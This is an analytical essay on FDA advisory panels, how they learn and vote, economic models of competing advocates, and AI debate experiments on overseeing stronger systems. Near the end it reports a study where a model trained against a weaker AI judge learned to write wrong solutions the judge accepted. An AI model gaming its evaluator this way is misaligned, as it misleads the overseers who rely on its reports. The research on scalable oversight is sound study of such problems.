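The investment bank Jefferies found that the FDA went against three of seven panel votes in 2025, compared with 16% of votes from 2020 to 2024, according to BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*. The agency approved UroGen's Zusduri and GlaxoSmithKline's Blenrep after negative votes, and rejected Seikagaku's SI-6603 after a positive one. Seven votes are too few to establish that the FDA's rate of disagreement changed. If the underlying rate had stayed at 16%, three or more disagreements in seven votes would happen about 9% of the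 time.

The hostility to panels continued into 2026. Lawrence reported that a senior official, speaking anonymously at a March press conference, called them slow and costly and said that members "do not do their homework." Three agency officials also told Lawrence that the White House now had to approve new members, a job that career staff used to do. If political appointees choose members who already share their views, panel votes could match the FDA's decisions more often while the panels become less useful as an independent check.

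The FDA resumed panels on individual products that spring and summer, with meetings on cancer drugs in April, Moderna's flu vaccine in June, and deramiocel and RP1 in July. By July an acting commissioner had reversed some of the previous commissioner's policies, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*.

The FDA's recruitment drive, announced on September 30, went further, seeking scientific experts for every committee with a current or expected vacancy. Kyle Diamantas, then the acting commissioner, praised the panels' "independent expertise and rigorous scrutiny," a sharp change from the official's remarks in March. In the announcement, the FDA did not commit to holding more meetings or to any criteria for referring products.

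Sara Brenner returned as acting FDA commissioner in December, and some analysts doubt that the agency will have a permanent head before President Trump's term ends (Gardner (2026), in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*).

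## Does what panel members read and hear change their votes, and do they vote well?

Panel members seem to learn from what they hear at meetings, and the most detailed study suggests that cutting their discussions short would make their recommendations worse. Researchers work from transcripts, which record every speech and vote, but nobody records what members read. No study appears to have compared panels that received different kinds of briefing documents.

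### Turning speech into a signal

In *Innovation Adoption by Committee*, Canen and Iaryczower (2024) tried to measure how panels learn during a meeting. They collected data on 361 meetings between January 2007 and March 2020, with 803 voting questions and 10,390 individual votes.

To score whether a presenter's words favored approval, the researchers started with the explanations members give after voting. They used a statistical model to find which words and two-word phrases in those explanations went with yes votes and which with no votes. For example, "impress" and "potential benefit" counted in favor, and "concern" counted against. The researchers then divided everything the presenters had said into blocks of 300 terms and scored each block as if it were a member's explanation.

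Next, they modeled how members would learn from these blocks. In the model, a product is either good (safe and effective) or bad, and nobody knows which. Presenters' blocks score higher on average for good products, but the scores vary so much that one block is only weak evidence of whether a product is good. For the cancer panel, the estimated averages are 0.53 for good products and 0.23 for bad ones, with a standard deviation of 0.47.

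Members update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. The arithmetic is simplest in log odds, the natural logarithm of the probability that the product is good divided by the probability that it is bad. Each block changes the log odds by this amount:

change = [(G − B) / σ²] × [s − (G + B) / 2]

Here, s is the block's score, G and B are the average scores for good and bad products, and σ is the standard deviation. For the cancer panel, the first bracket is about 1.37 and the midpoint between G and B is about 0.38.

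Suppose a member initially thinks a drug has a 50% chance of being good, which is a log odds of 0. A block that scores 0.6 adds 1.37 × (0.6 − 0.38), or 0.30, and raises the member's belief to 57%. If the next block scores 0.1, it subtracts 0.38 and the belief falls to 48%. Even mild praise, with a score of 0.3, would lower the belief slightly, because presenters speak favorably most of the time.

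After each block, the panel can hear more or stop and vote. More information might prevent a mistake, but hearing it takes time and could persuade other members to vote in a way that one member thinks is wrong. The panel therefore continues while it is unsure whether the product is good, and stops once the product looks clearly good or clearly bad. Members also differ in which mistake they fear more. A member who values rejecting a bad product twice as much as approving a good one will vote yes only if they think the chance that it is good exceeds 67%.

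### How accurate are the panels?

Canen and Iaryczower estimated that, for a typical case, the chance of a correct recommendation was above 80% in seven of fifteen committees and below 50% in four. Those four were the antimicrobial, endocrine and cardiovascular drug committees and a category that pools several smaller committees.

A figure below 50% doesn't mean that the members misunderstood the evidence. In the model, nearly all of these committees' shortfall relative to the cancer panel comes from their preferences. The antimicrobial and endocrine committees approved almost every good product but also many bad ones, while the cardiovascular committee did the opposite. Someone who mainly wants to keep bad drugs off the market could reasonably prefer the cardiovascular committee to one with a higher overall score.

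The researchers then simulated changes to the meetings. Cutting discussion to almost nothing lowered estimated accuracy by more than 10 percentage points in eight committees, and halving it usually lowered accuracy too. Letting a majority end the discussion, instead of waiting until everyone was ready, made little difference. Replacing the members with government scientists or people from top research institutions often raised accuracy slightly. Canen and Iaryczower note that discussion might not have helped, because members have the research before they arrive.

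These results depend heavily on the model, which sorts products into two groups by how favorably presenters talked about them and treats the favorable group as the products that deserved approval. The model includes no information about whether a product later turned out to be safe or effective, so if a company made a persuasive case for a drug that didn't work, the model could count a vote for that drug as correct.

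Using members' own explanations of their votes to score the speeches adds a second problem. People can give reasons that had little to do with their vote, and words that often accompany a yes vote need not be evidence of anything. For example, "fda" is one of the words that count most strongly in favor of approval.

The study's own check gives only weak support for its scores. Members were more likely to vote yes when the model implied a higher belief that the product was good, as they should have been, but the effect was tiny. An increase of 10 in the log odds, enough to take someone from 50% to more than 99.99% certainty, went with an increase of only 3.5 to 4.8 percentage points in the chance of a yes vote. This may be partly because the model treats each block as new evidence, even when a presenter repeats a point.

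I therefore put little weight on the accuracy figures for individual committees. The finding that discussion helps is more believable because it holds for most committees and under different assumptions about the case, but it still comes from a simulation.

### Whose words count?

The ideal study for comparing sponsor and FDA accounts would analyze each side's words separately. Canen and Iaryczower do so only in a side analysis of 23,667 blocks. Presenters' answers to questions scored lower than their prepared talks, which makes sense because presenters have less control over the subject when answering questions. FDA speakers scored slightly higher than other presenters, which is odd, since FDA staff usually raise the doubts. Their frequent use of the word "fda" may explain the difference. The main model pools all presenters, so it can't show whether members learned more from the company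 or the agency.

Newham and Midjord (2021), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, offer a more direct clue. They analyzed 10,466 votes on new drug applications from 1996 to 2014 and gave each question an "FDA reviewer score" of −1, 0 or 1, apparently for an unfavorable, neutral or favorable review. Members were 14 percentage points less likely to vote yes when the score was −1 than when it was 0, and 18 points more likely when it was 1. The differences between types of member were all smaller than these.

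This is the closest the research comes to measuring how well votes match the agency's view. But it doesn't show that the agency's view influenced the votes, since good data would impress both reviewers and panel members.

### Voting in turn or all at once

Until 2007, panel members voted aloud, one after another. In 1999 a panel considered the painkiller Vioxx, which its maker withdrew five years later. The first member the chair called on said, "I was hoping I wouldn't be the first one for this difficult question."

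In the summer of 2007, panel members began voting simultaneously, at first by raising their hands and later by machine. Urfalino and Costa (2010), in *Public and Oral Voting in FDA s’ Advisory Committees*, place the change in a period of controversy over drug safety and industry influence. In February 2005, a panel had narrowly supported keeping two anti-inflammatory drugs, including Vioxx, on the market or returning them to it. Ten of its 32 members turned out to have financial ties to drug companies. Critics suspected that conformity on panels helped the industry, and large majorities in panel votes made them more suspicious.

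The change let researchers compare meetings before and after it. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, published in *Management Science*, covers 563 meetings on drugs and devices from 1999 to 2016. The researchers also checked whether drugs that panels recommended and the FDA approved were later withdrawn or given new boxed warnings, the FDA's most serious label warnings.

| Outcome | Voting in turn | Voting at once |
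| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions with a unanimous vote | About 45% | About 26% |
| Drugs later withdrawn or discontinued over safety or efficacy | 6 of 70 (8.6%) | 5 of 145 (3.4%) |
| Drugs approved without a boxed warning that later received one | 14 of 43 (32.6%) | 6 of 68 (8.8%) |
| Drugs approved with a boxed warning that later received a stronger one | 6 of 27 (22.2%) | 14 of 77 (18.2%) |

After adjusting for the product, the question and the makeup of the panel, the researchers estimated a smaller fall in unanimity, from 44.5% to 32.1%.

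Discussions also became broader. The researchers represented each word as a point in a 100-dimensional space, where words with similar meanings are close together, and calculated how widely each meeting's words were spread. The spread increased by an average of about 3% along each dimension. That is a modest change, and a wider vocabulary isn't necessarily more useful. But other changes also suggest broader discussion. Members shared the speaking time more equally, and the proportion of their questions that they addressed to a colleague by name rose from 8.0% to 9.9%.

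The safety results are encouraging because, unlike Canen and Iaryczower's accuracy estimates, they are based on events outside the meetings. Panels also recommended a slightly higher share of drugs after the change, so they had not simply become more cautious. However, when the researchers adjusted for how long each drug had been on the market, only the fall in new boxed warnings was statistically significant.

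Even that result might have little to do with voting. In the study, 39% of drugs under the old system had a boxed warning from the start, compared with 53% under the new one. If the FDA was putting warnings on risky drugs earlier, fewer drugs would need one later. Better panel discussions could have contributed, but so could the agency's own response to the Vioxx scandal. Every panel switched at about the same time, so the study has no comparison group to separate these explanations. It also can't count good drugs that panels wrongly rejected, because most of them never reached the market.

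### Copying or learning?

Researchers disagree about why unanimous votes became less common. Newham and Midjord emphasize herding, in which members follow earlier voters despite their own reading of the evidence. They estimate that about half of members were willing to take earlier votes into account. Earlier votes usually agreed with what a member already thought, so herding changed only about 9% of votes.

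In Newham and Midjord's simulations of evenly balanced questions, voting in turn raised the share of unanimous votes from 9% to 25%, so it can make a panel look more united to outsiders. Members who follow earlier votes can also settle on the right answer, and Newham and Midjord attribute the advantage of simultaneous voting to the rare occasions when they settle on the wrong one.

*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* puts more weight on the discussion before the vote. Members who vote simultaneously have to ask for their colleagues' views beforehand, because they can't wait to hear the others' votes and reasons before casting their own. On this account, simultaneous voting reveals disagreement that members used to hide and also creates some, because members hear about more aspects of the problem.

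The researchers attribute just over half of the fall in unanimity to broader discussion. Once they account for it, the remaining effect of the voting rule is no longer statistically significant, but the estimate is so imprecise that its 95% confidence interval also includes the full original effect. The study therefore supports the discussion explanation but does not rule out a large role for herding.

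Newham and Midjord's model leaves out discussion. The order of votes could help decide between the two accounts, because herding should make later voters more likely to agree with the person before them. Their data show only a faint pattern of this kind. Each additional seat along the table raised the chance of a matching vote by about 0.2 percentage points under the old system and lowered it by about 0.1 points under the new one. The difference between the two systems is not statistically significant by the usual standard.

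A third possibility is that some of the old unanimity came from members gradually settling on an easier question than the one the FDA had asked. When members explained their votes as they cast them, an early speaker could change how later ones understood the question. The FDA gave this as one of its reasons for the reform, and Urfalino and Costa stress that the new procedure separated the vote from the explanation.

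All three accounts support simultaneous voting, but they have different implications for preparation. If members work harder when they can't rely on each other's votes, they may also read their briefing documents more carefully, but neither study measured reading.

### Who is voting

Members' backgrounds usually have a small effect on their votes. Canen and Iaryczower found that preferences varied much more from case to case than among members considering the same case. Government scientists were about 6 percentage points less likely than otherwise similar members to vote yes, and physicians about 2 points more likely.

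Experience seems to make members more skeptical. *Voting behavior during FDA Medical Device Advisory Committee panel meetings* (Maisel-Campbell, Schlessinger and colleagues, 2022) covers 49 device meetings from 2011 to 2016. The odds that a member voted against approval rose by about 10% with each additional meeting the member had attended. Newham and Midjord likewise found that regular members were slightly less likely than temporary members to vote yes on drugs.

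Temporary members, who make up about half of drug-panel voters, also appear easier to influence. Newham and Midjord estimated that 55% of them were willing to follow earlier votes, compared with 38% of regular members. Simultaneous voting removes that influence, but a newcomer who has seen few briefing documents might still be more easily swayed by a confidently written one.

Newham and Midjord also found that, of the two kinds of lay representative, patient representatives were more likely than other members to vote yes and consumer representatives were less likely. In the model, a patient representative needs to be only 49% sure that yes is the right answer to vote yes, while a consumer representative needs to be 67% sure.

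Maisel-Campbell and colleagues found that device panel members who talked more were more likely to dissent or abstain. Biostatisticians spoke the most, and unanimous panels had a larger share of them. A statistician may help colleagues agree on what the data show. But the FDA may also invite more statisticians to certain kinds of meetings, so adding one to a panel would not necessarily produce agreement.

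Where members sit may also affect how they vote. Maisel-Campbell and colleagues cite an earlier study that found members' votes were significantly related to their places at the table, which can determine the order of speaking and voting.

### Financial ties and public speakers

The research on financial ties is less alarming than the 2005 scandal. In *Conflicts of Interest on Expert Committees*, Cooper and Golec found little significant evidence that drug panel members voted in their own financial interests. Expertise and links to advocacy groups predicted their votes better. Maisel-Campbell and colleagues describe an earlier study by Lurie and colleagues that found only a weak association between financial ties and votes for approval.

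Cooper and Golec report that panels' average expertise fell sharply after an act of Congress effectively excluded people with ties. In the *Management Science* study, panels whose members had larger declared conflicts had somewhat broader discussions, perhaps because the FDA had granted exceptions to people with rare knowledge.

These averages cover only the ties that researchers could find. They don't show that a particular member with a large stake in a decision would be impartial. Public trust is a separate reason for strict rules. According to Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy, a review of 385 meetings found that 27% of them included at least one voting member with a disclosed appearance of conflict.

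Much less is known about the people who speak at the open public hearing. Maisel-Campbell and colleagues found that only 1% of device panel members' words came in questions and answers during the hearing. Members questioned public speakers at 10 of the 49 meetings, and questioned patients at two. They often asked about a doctor's financial interests or experience with the device.

A speaker can influence members who ask no questions. One member of the cancer panel, explaining a hesitant yes vote, regretted not hearing from patients who had taken the drug.

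### Hard votes, and meetings without votes

That member's remark comes from *Difficulty With Binary Voting Among FDA Oncology Advisory Committee Members*, by Greenberg, Hopen and colleagues (2025). They read 990 explanations that members of the cancer panel gave for their votes from 2008 to 2022, looking for signs that the member had struggled to choose between yes and no. They found such signs in 92 of the explanations, or 9.3%.

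The most common reason members gave for finding a vote hard was an unconvincing post hoc analysis, meaning one the company devised after seeing the data. It came up in 28 of the 92 explanations, more often among members who voted against the drug. Patients' need for new treatments was second, with 23, and came up more often among members who voted in favor. So the difficulty was often the kind of dispute over analysis that separate sponsor and FDA documents set out.

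The wording of the question also made a difference. About 4% of votes on whether to approve a drug were difficult, compared with about 9% of votes on the almost identical-sounding question of whether its benefits outweighed its risks. One member believed that a drug worked and deserved approval, and complained of having to vote on a different question. Daval and colleagues also found that the FDA's wording varied widely for questions about the same kind of decision, but they left the effect on votes to future research.

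Greenberg and colleagues concluded that yes-or-no votes are accurate enough in most cases. The researchers may have missed some doubts, since experts have reasons to sound sure in public. Still, the low figure weakens one argument for dropping votes.

Pink Sheet's *No Vote, No Mandate?* reports that Robert Califf, as FDA commissioner, wanted panels to move away from "gladiator votes" on a single question and spend more effort on discussion. The article uses an opioid meeting to illustrate the drawbacks of Califf's approach. Peter Stein, then head of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, said that review divisions were under no pressure to hold votes or avoid them, as long as they got the advice they needed (Pink Sheet's *Adcomm Reform*).

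Another argument for voting is legal. *FDA AdComm Approvability Recommendation Voting* (2019) cites statutes that set up panels to give recommendations on approval. The quoted passages support the view that panels should take a position on the product, but they don't specify a yes-or-no vote, so a written recommendation might also satisfy them.

The case for keeping votes is stronger on practical grounds. A vote commits each member to an answer and makes it obvious when the FDA decides otherwise. If the *Management Science* researchers are right, expecting a vote also gives members a reason to question each other, so a discussion without one might be less thorough. The FDA could keep the vote and also ask members how confident they are. Greenberg and colleagues mention this option but warn that the answers may be harder to interpret. It would at least distinguish a firm vote from a close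 one, like that of the cancer panelist who said, "It was 51-49 in my head."

### The missing experiment

All this research compares voting rules, amounts of discussion or kinds of members, and none of it compares briefing documents. In Canen and Iaryczower's model, anything members learned from reading would be part of their belief before the first presentation. That starting belief is one of the study's least precise estimates. For the cancer panel it is 35%, with a standard error of 51 percentage points, so almost any value is possible.

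Comparing votes at FDA meetings that used separate documents with votes at meetings that used combined ones gives only weak evidence about the format's effect. Sponsors often choose the format, and the combined version is mainly for cancer drugs, so a difference in votes could easily come from the drugs or the companies.

A proper test would assign documents at random. Researchers could take old applications for which a later trial settled whether the product worked, disguise the product names, and recruit experts like those who serve on panels. Each expert would get one of four packages:

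| Package | What a comparison would show |
| --- | --- |
| Sponsor's document only | The starting point |
| FDA's document only | Whether an independent review is enough by itself |
| Both documents, separately | Whether having two accounts improves on either one |
| Both accounts in a combined document | Whether the format matters when the content is the same |

Everyone would have the same reading time, since otherwise an advantage for two documents might come from longer study. The experts would privately estimate the chance that the product works and list any flaws they found in the evidence. They would then watch both sides' presentations, discuss the case in groups and vote simultaneously. Measuring their views before and after the presentations is important because real panels always hear from both sides, so the documents might make a large difference at first that disappears by the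 time of the vote.

The choice of cases could decide the result. If the FDA's reviewers had been right about nearly every product, experts could score well just by deferring to them. So the set would need cases where the reviewers were too harsh or too lenient, as well as cases where the sponsor was wrong.

The experiment would also need about 350 independent judgments per package to have the usual 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 60% to 70% correct. Judgments from experts who review the same product, or who have just discussed it as a group, are not fully independent, so the real number would be higher. The FDA holds too few panels to run such a trial on current applications, but it would be feasible with past cases and individual experts.

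## When do two competing accounts inform a decision better than one?

Economists have modeled decision makers who depend on information from people with a stake in the outcome, and AI researchers have run experiments in which one or two AI systems advise a less knowledgeable judge. Nobody has tested the question directly by randomly assigning briefing documents to expert panels.

### What a reader can learn from one side

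*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) considers parties that can withhold evidence but cannot lie. Suppose a seller knows its product's grade, from A to E, and can prove it. A seller with an A will do so. Buyers will then assume that any silent seller has a B or worse, which gives a seller with a B a reason to prove that grade, and so on down the scale. A wary buyer can therefore learn the truth from one interested party by treating silence as bad news.

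This works only if the reader knows what the party wants and what evidence it has. An FDA panel member knows that the sponsor wants approval but can't easily tell from the sponsor's document how many analyses the sponsor ran.

Milgrom and Roberts found that competition can make up for a reader's lack of knowledge or wariness if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Whenever the reader is about to make the wrong decision, some party must prefer the right one and have the evidence to change the reader's mind. Then even a reader who never wonders what is missing will decide correctly. Two competitors don't always meet this condition. For example, two companies with similar drugs compete for the same patients, but neither gains by publicizing a side effect that both drugs share.

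The argument also covers only evidence that already exists. A company that fears a bad result may not run the test. A later survey of this theory, *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (2009), considers whether sellers will test too little or too much when testing and reporting cost money. A reviewer working from the company's data can point out a missing test but can't supply its result.

### A numerical example

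Suppose a panel member initially thinks a product is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. A safe product passes each test 80% of the time and an unsafe one 50% of the time, independently of its other results. Each pass multiplies the odds that the product is safe by 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, and each failure multiplies them by 0.2/0.5, or 0.4.

The company ran eight tests. The product passed four and failed four, and the company reports only the passes.

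| What the member has read | Odds of "safe" | Probability of "safe" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 1 | 50% |
| Four passes, taken at face value | 1.6⁴ = 6.55 | 87% |
| Four passes, with doubts about missing tests | 1.36 | 58% |
| Four passes and four failures | 1.6⁴ × 0.4⁴ = 0.17 | 14% |

A trusting member who reads the company's document raises their estimate from 50% to 87%, then lowers it to 14% when a reviewer adds the failed tests. A wary member who knew there had been eight tests would infer that the unreported ones had failed, and would reach 14% without the second document.

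The third row is for a member who knows that the company reports only passes, but thinks four tests and eight tests are equally likely. A safe product has a 41% chance of passing four tests out of four and a 4.6% chance of passing exactly four out of eight, an average of 22.8%. For an unsafe product, the chances are 6.3% and 27.3%, an average of 16.8%. The company's report therefore multiplies the odds that the product is safe by 22.8/16.8, or 1.36.

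If the reviewer reveals four failures in the second document, this member's probability falls from 58% to 14%. If the reviewer confirms there were only four tests, it rises to 87%. An honest company can therefore benefit from an independent account too, because a wary reader would otherwise suspect it of hiding something.

### Who will look for the evidence?

*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) asks how to motivate people to find evidence. In its model, a decision maker favors one of two causes if there is evidence for only that cause, and keeps the status quo if there is evidence for both or neither. The decision maker can't observe how hard anyone searched and can pay people only according to the final decision.

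Suppose a search for evidence for one cause costs $100 and succeeds 40% of the time. A single investigator who did nothing would leave the status quo in place, so the decision maker has to pay the investigator for decisions that change it. Searching for evidence for both causes instead of one raises the chance of a change only from 40% to 48%, because evidence for the two causes sometimes cancels out.

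The second search thus costs the investigator $100 and raises the chance of being paid by only 8 percentage points. The payment has to be at least $1,250 to make that search worthwhile, so the decision maker pays an average of $600 for $200 of work. If searches succeeded half the time or more, no payment would be enough. An investigator who found evidence on both sides would also gain by hiding the evidence for one side.

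Two advocates, each paid only when their own cause wins, don't have this conflict. If both search, each wins 24% of the time. Paying the winner about $417 is enough to motivate both to search, so the decision maker spends $200 on average.

The advantage of advocates doesn't seem to depend entirely on this unusual way of paying people. *Partisan Advocates*, in the *Bulletin of Economic Research*, extends the model to contracts that also reward information and still finds that advocates cost less than impartial agents.

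### Two advocates or one neutral investigator?

A decision maker can learn more from an advocate's silence than from an investigator's failure to find something. *Partisan Advocates* and the model it extends concern the effort of finding evidence. Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, instead compared what an arbitrator learns from two opposing parties with what the arbitrator learns by investigating alone. The arbitrator learned more from the opposing parties, even when the arbitrator was, on average, as well informed as they were.

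The advantage comes from the burden of proof. If a company would almost certainly have any favorable evidence that exists, its failure to present any is a strong reason to doubt its case. An arbitrator can therefore rule against the better-informed party unless it proves its claim. An earlier version of the paper, *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (1997), adds that each improvement in an interested party's information is worth more than the last, but that this is not true of the arbitrator's information.

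Neutrality also has advantages. *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) compares models of two systems. In one, each party presents its most favorable evidence, and the decision depends on the difference between the parties' evidence. In the other, a neutral investigator averages a sample of the evidence. The parties had better information, the investigator was unbiased, and neither system was always better.

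### The conditions for a useful second account

Readers have to be able to check statements, or someone has to be able to punish false ones. In the numerical example, the company's report would be worthless if it could invent passes. Real disputes usually fall between perfect proof and free invention. *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony* (Emons and Fluet, 2009) models this middle case, in which parties can misstate evidence, but only at some loss to themselves.

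Both sides also need access to the evidence. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016), in *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces*, found that more competition tends to reveal more information when every party can produce any kind of evidence. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017), in *Competition in Persuasion*, showed that the effect is ambiguous when parties lack this ability. Roughly, their condition is that each party can reveal more by itself, whatever the others do. An FDA reviewer with patient-level data comes close to meeting this condition for completed trials, but an outside critic who has read only the company's report does not.

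Some laboratory evidence supports the basic prediction. In *Competition in Persuasion*, Wu and Ye (2021) compared a single sender of information with two competing senders who revealed it publicly, one after the other. The two senders together revealed more information than the single sender.

Finally, the two accounts must not share interests or mistakes. If the reviewer in the example repeated the company's four passes, and the panel member counted them as new results, the odds would rise to 1.6⁸, or about 43. The member would be 98% sure the product was safe, when the probability given all eight results was 14%. Something similar could have happened with aducanumab, because Biogen and the FDA's neurology office had developed their analysis together.

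### How much of this applies to an FDA reviewer?

An FDA reviewer is closer to a neutral investigator than to an opposing advocate. The sponsor fits Dewatripont and Tirole's model of advocates well, since it pays for its own search for evidence and earns money only if its product is approved. But nobody pays the reviewer for rejecting a product, or for arguing against it as hard as a rival would.

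The strongest results about competition therefore don't apply directly. Dewatripont and Tirole give no reason to expect a salaried reviewer to search as hard for flaws as a paid opponent would. A trusting panel member also can't rely on Milgrom and Roberts's guarantee, which holds only if somebody wants the right decision whenever the panel is about to make the wrong one.

The burden of proof does carry over, because it already lies with the sponsor. The sponsor usually knows the most about its product, so panel members can reasonably hold missing evidence against the sponsor. The numerical example also applies, because it requires only a reviewer who reports what the sponsor left out, whatever the reviewer's motive.

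The FDA's system also avoids part of the trade-off that Kobayashi and Froeb described. Investigators normally have worse information than the parties, but FDA reviewers work from the sponsor's own data. None of these models covers exactly this case, in which an interested party and a neutral investigator have the same evidence.

### Experiments with one, two or no advisers

AI researchers became interested in competing accounts because people may soon have to judge the work of systems that know more than they do. In a method called debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a less informed judge picks one. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single system argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. The judge can usually ask the system questions.

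In early experiments, Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that short debates between people did not significantly improve judges' accuracy on reading-comprehension questions. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported much better results with AI advisers. Judges answered questions about science-fiction stories that only the advisers could read. The advisers could quote passages, and software confirmed that the quotations were real. Human judges with two advisers were right 88% of the time, almost as often as people in earlier research who could read the stories (89%).

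Two later studies gave human judges harder topics. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested 121 claims about COVID-19 on people with either mainstream or skeptical views of the disease. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used unfamiliar scientific and technological developments, chosen so that about half the judges began with a false general belief.

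| Study and judges | No adviser | One adviser | Two advisers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Khan and colleagues, people | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues, AI | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Rahman and colleagues, people | 61%; 63% | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues, people | 51%; 41% | 49% | 58% |
| Carro and colleagues, AI (Claude Sonnet 4) | 84%; 85% | 77% | 79% |

Where the table gives two figures for no adviser, they are the judges' first answers in the one-adviser and two-adviser groups, in that order.

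Two advisers beat one in every row of the table, but the sizes of the gaps need careful interpretation. In the study by Carro and colleagues, the human judges in the two-adviser group were right only 41% of the time before hearing the advisers, which is worse than guessing. Some of their improvement could have come from reconsidering a bad first answer. It is fairer to compare the final scores, which were 58% with two advisers and 49% with one. However, the reported percentages imply only about 92 and 80 judges in the two groups, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

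The study by Rahman and colleagues is stronger, with 448 sessions for each method. When a lone adviser argued against a judge's correct first answer, the judge kept that answer only 49% of the time. Judges with mainstream views switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 23% of all one-adviser sessions, compared with 9% of two-adviser sessions.

When Khan and colleagues selected the most persuasive arguments for each adviser, AI judges became more accurate with two advisers but less accurate with one. If briefing documents work similarly, a persuasive sponsor document would be most likely to mislead panel members when they have nothing to compare it with.

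### When two advisers add little

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested AI judges on nine tasks, including mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images. Two advisers beat one throughout, but they clearly beat no adviser only when they had a source text that the judge lacked. When the judge had the same information, the gain was small or absent, and judges that read the source text did better than those given two advisers' arguments about it.

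FDA panel members fall somewhere between judges with the story and judges without it. They don't see the complete patient data, which makes them more like judges without the story, but their expertise lets them evaluate much of the argument unaided.

Kenton and colleagues also compared the methods when the main adviser argued for an answer it had chosen rather than one it was assigned, which is closer to a sponsor's position. A lone adviser was equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. With an opponent present, judges were much better at rejecting wrong answers but somewhat worse at accepting right ones. On the reading tasks, the adviser chose correctly 88% of the time, and judges were more accurate overall without the opponent.

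A second account can therefore reduce the number of correct decisions while preventing some of the worst mistakes. Whether it is worth having depends on how often the first party is right and how much worse it is to approve a bad product than to reject a good one.

Whether two advisers help also depends on the judge. Carro and colleagues found that two advisers raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72% to 48%. They suggest that the small models were too weak to evaluate the arguments. So results from AI judges are a poor guide to what a panel of specialists would do.

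Carro's human judges were no more accurate after discussing what they had heard from the two advisers (62%) than before (63%). The accuracy of independent votes, combined and weighted by confidence, rose from 46% before the debate to 65% after it. The judges were members of the public who talked for 3 to 10 minutes, so the result is weak evidence against the longer discussions on FDA panels, which did well in Canen and Iaryczower's simulations.

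### An adviser that can agree

In most of these experiments, the second adviser has to disagree with the first, whereas an FDA reviewer can agree with the sponsor. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested an arrangement closer to the FDA's. One AI model wrote an answer to a coding or logic problem, and a second model, the critic, was free to agree or disagree with it. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct.

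Adding the critic raised the judge's score in three of five combinations of models, by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognizing correct and incorrect answers. Most of the gain came from rejecting wrong answers, which judges endorsed 7 to 10 percentage points less often than when they had input only from the model that wrote the answer.

Elasky and colleagues traced the difference to two conditions. The critic had to be better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers, and the judge had to check the critic's claims. In the successful combinations, judges did their own checking in at least 91% of the correct verdicts they reached with a critic present. In the other two, the figure was between 16% and 53%, and judges tended to summarize what the critic had written. This explanation is tentative because it rests on only five combinations.

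One round of critique produced nearly all the benefit, and judges reached the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases whether or not they saw rebuttals. This suggests that the sponsor's inability to answer the FDA's document in writing might matter less to the panel than it seems. But a reply could be more useful to a panel member, who often can't rerun a disputed statistical analysis, than to a coding judge, who can test a critic's counterexample directly.

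A critic can also learn to mislead, but adding one helped in an experiment by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026). In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, they trained a model on mathematics problems, rewarding it when a weaker AI judge accepted its solutions. Without a critic, accuracy peaked at about 73% and then fell as the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge would accept. With a critic, accuracy peaked at about 75% and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers themselves reached 77%.

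In preliminary runs, however, the critic began winning almost every case by writing long critiques, which the judge favored. The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) explores a different approach for judges who are much weaker than their advisers, in which the advisers try to resolve their disagreements instead of competing.

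### Why safety judgments are harder

In every experiment that reported accuracy, the researchers had an answer they could treat as correct. Khan and colleagues kept only questions that every reader with unlimited time answered correctly and considered unambiguous. Rahman and colleagues selected claims that people could verify with reliable sources. Elasky and colleagues chose coding and logic problems because a computer can check the answers. They call any benefit on tasks that are harder to check an untested hypothesis.

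Facts alone often can't settle whether something is safe enough. Two people can agree on every fact about a drug and still disagree about whether its benefits justify its risks. A second briefing document can correct factual errors without resolving how much risk to accept.

Two competing accounts may help less when the decisive evidence does not exist yet. In the story experiments, the answer was always in the text, so the adviser on the right side could usually quote something. A critic who correctly suspects a rare side effect may have no evidence until thousands of people have taken the drug. Being right is then much less of an advantage, and a confident company with many reassuring results could win the argument.

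Checking whether the method works is also harder for safety judgments. Researchers can count wrong answers about a story within minutes, but a mistaken safety judgment may take years to emerge, or may never emerge if the product stays off the market. The experiments are therefore a better guide to the factual disputes within a safety judgment, such as whether a company left out failed tests, than to the judgment itself.

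## Do AI deployment decisions already have anything like a paired briefing?

AI developers and outside reviewers have published several pairs of documents about the same model or incident. The pairs closest to the FDA's practice are the risk reports by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the reviews of those reports by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR has found real weaknesses in Anthropic's arguments. But its detailed reviews appeared after the models were in use, and nobody had to read both documents and then make a decision.

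### What developers publish

A developer releases a system card with a new model, mostly to report tests of what the model can do and how safely it behaves. A risk report is broader and presents an argument for how large the risks from a developer's models are. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. These categories overlap, since a risk report that divides its conclusion into claims and supports each one is close to a safety case.

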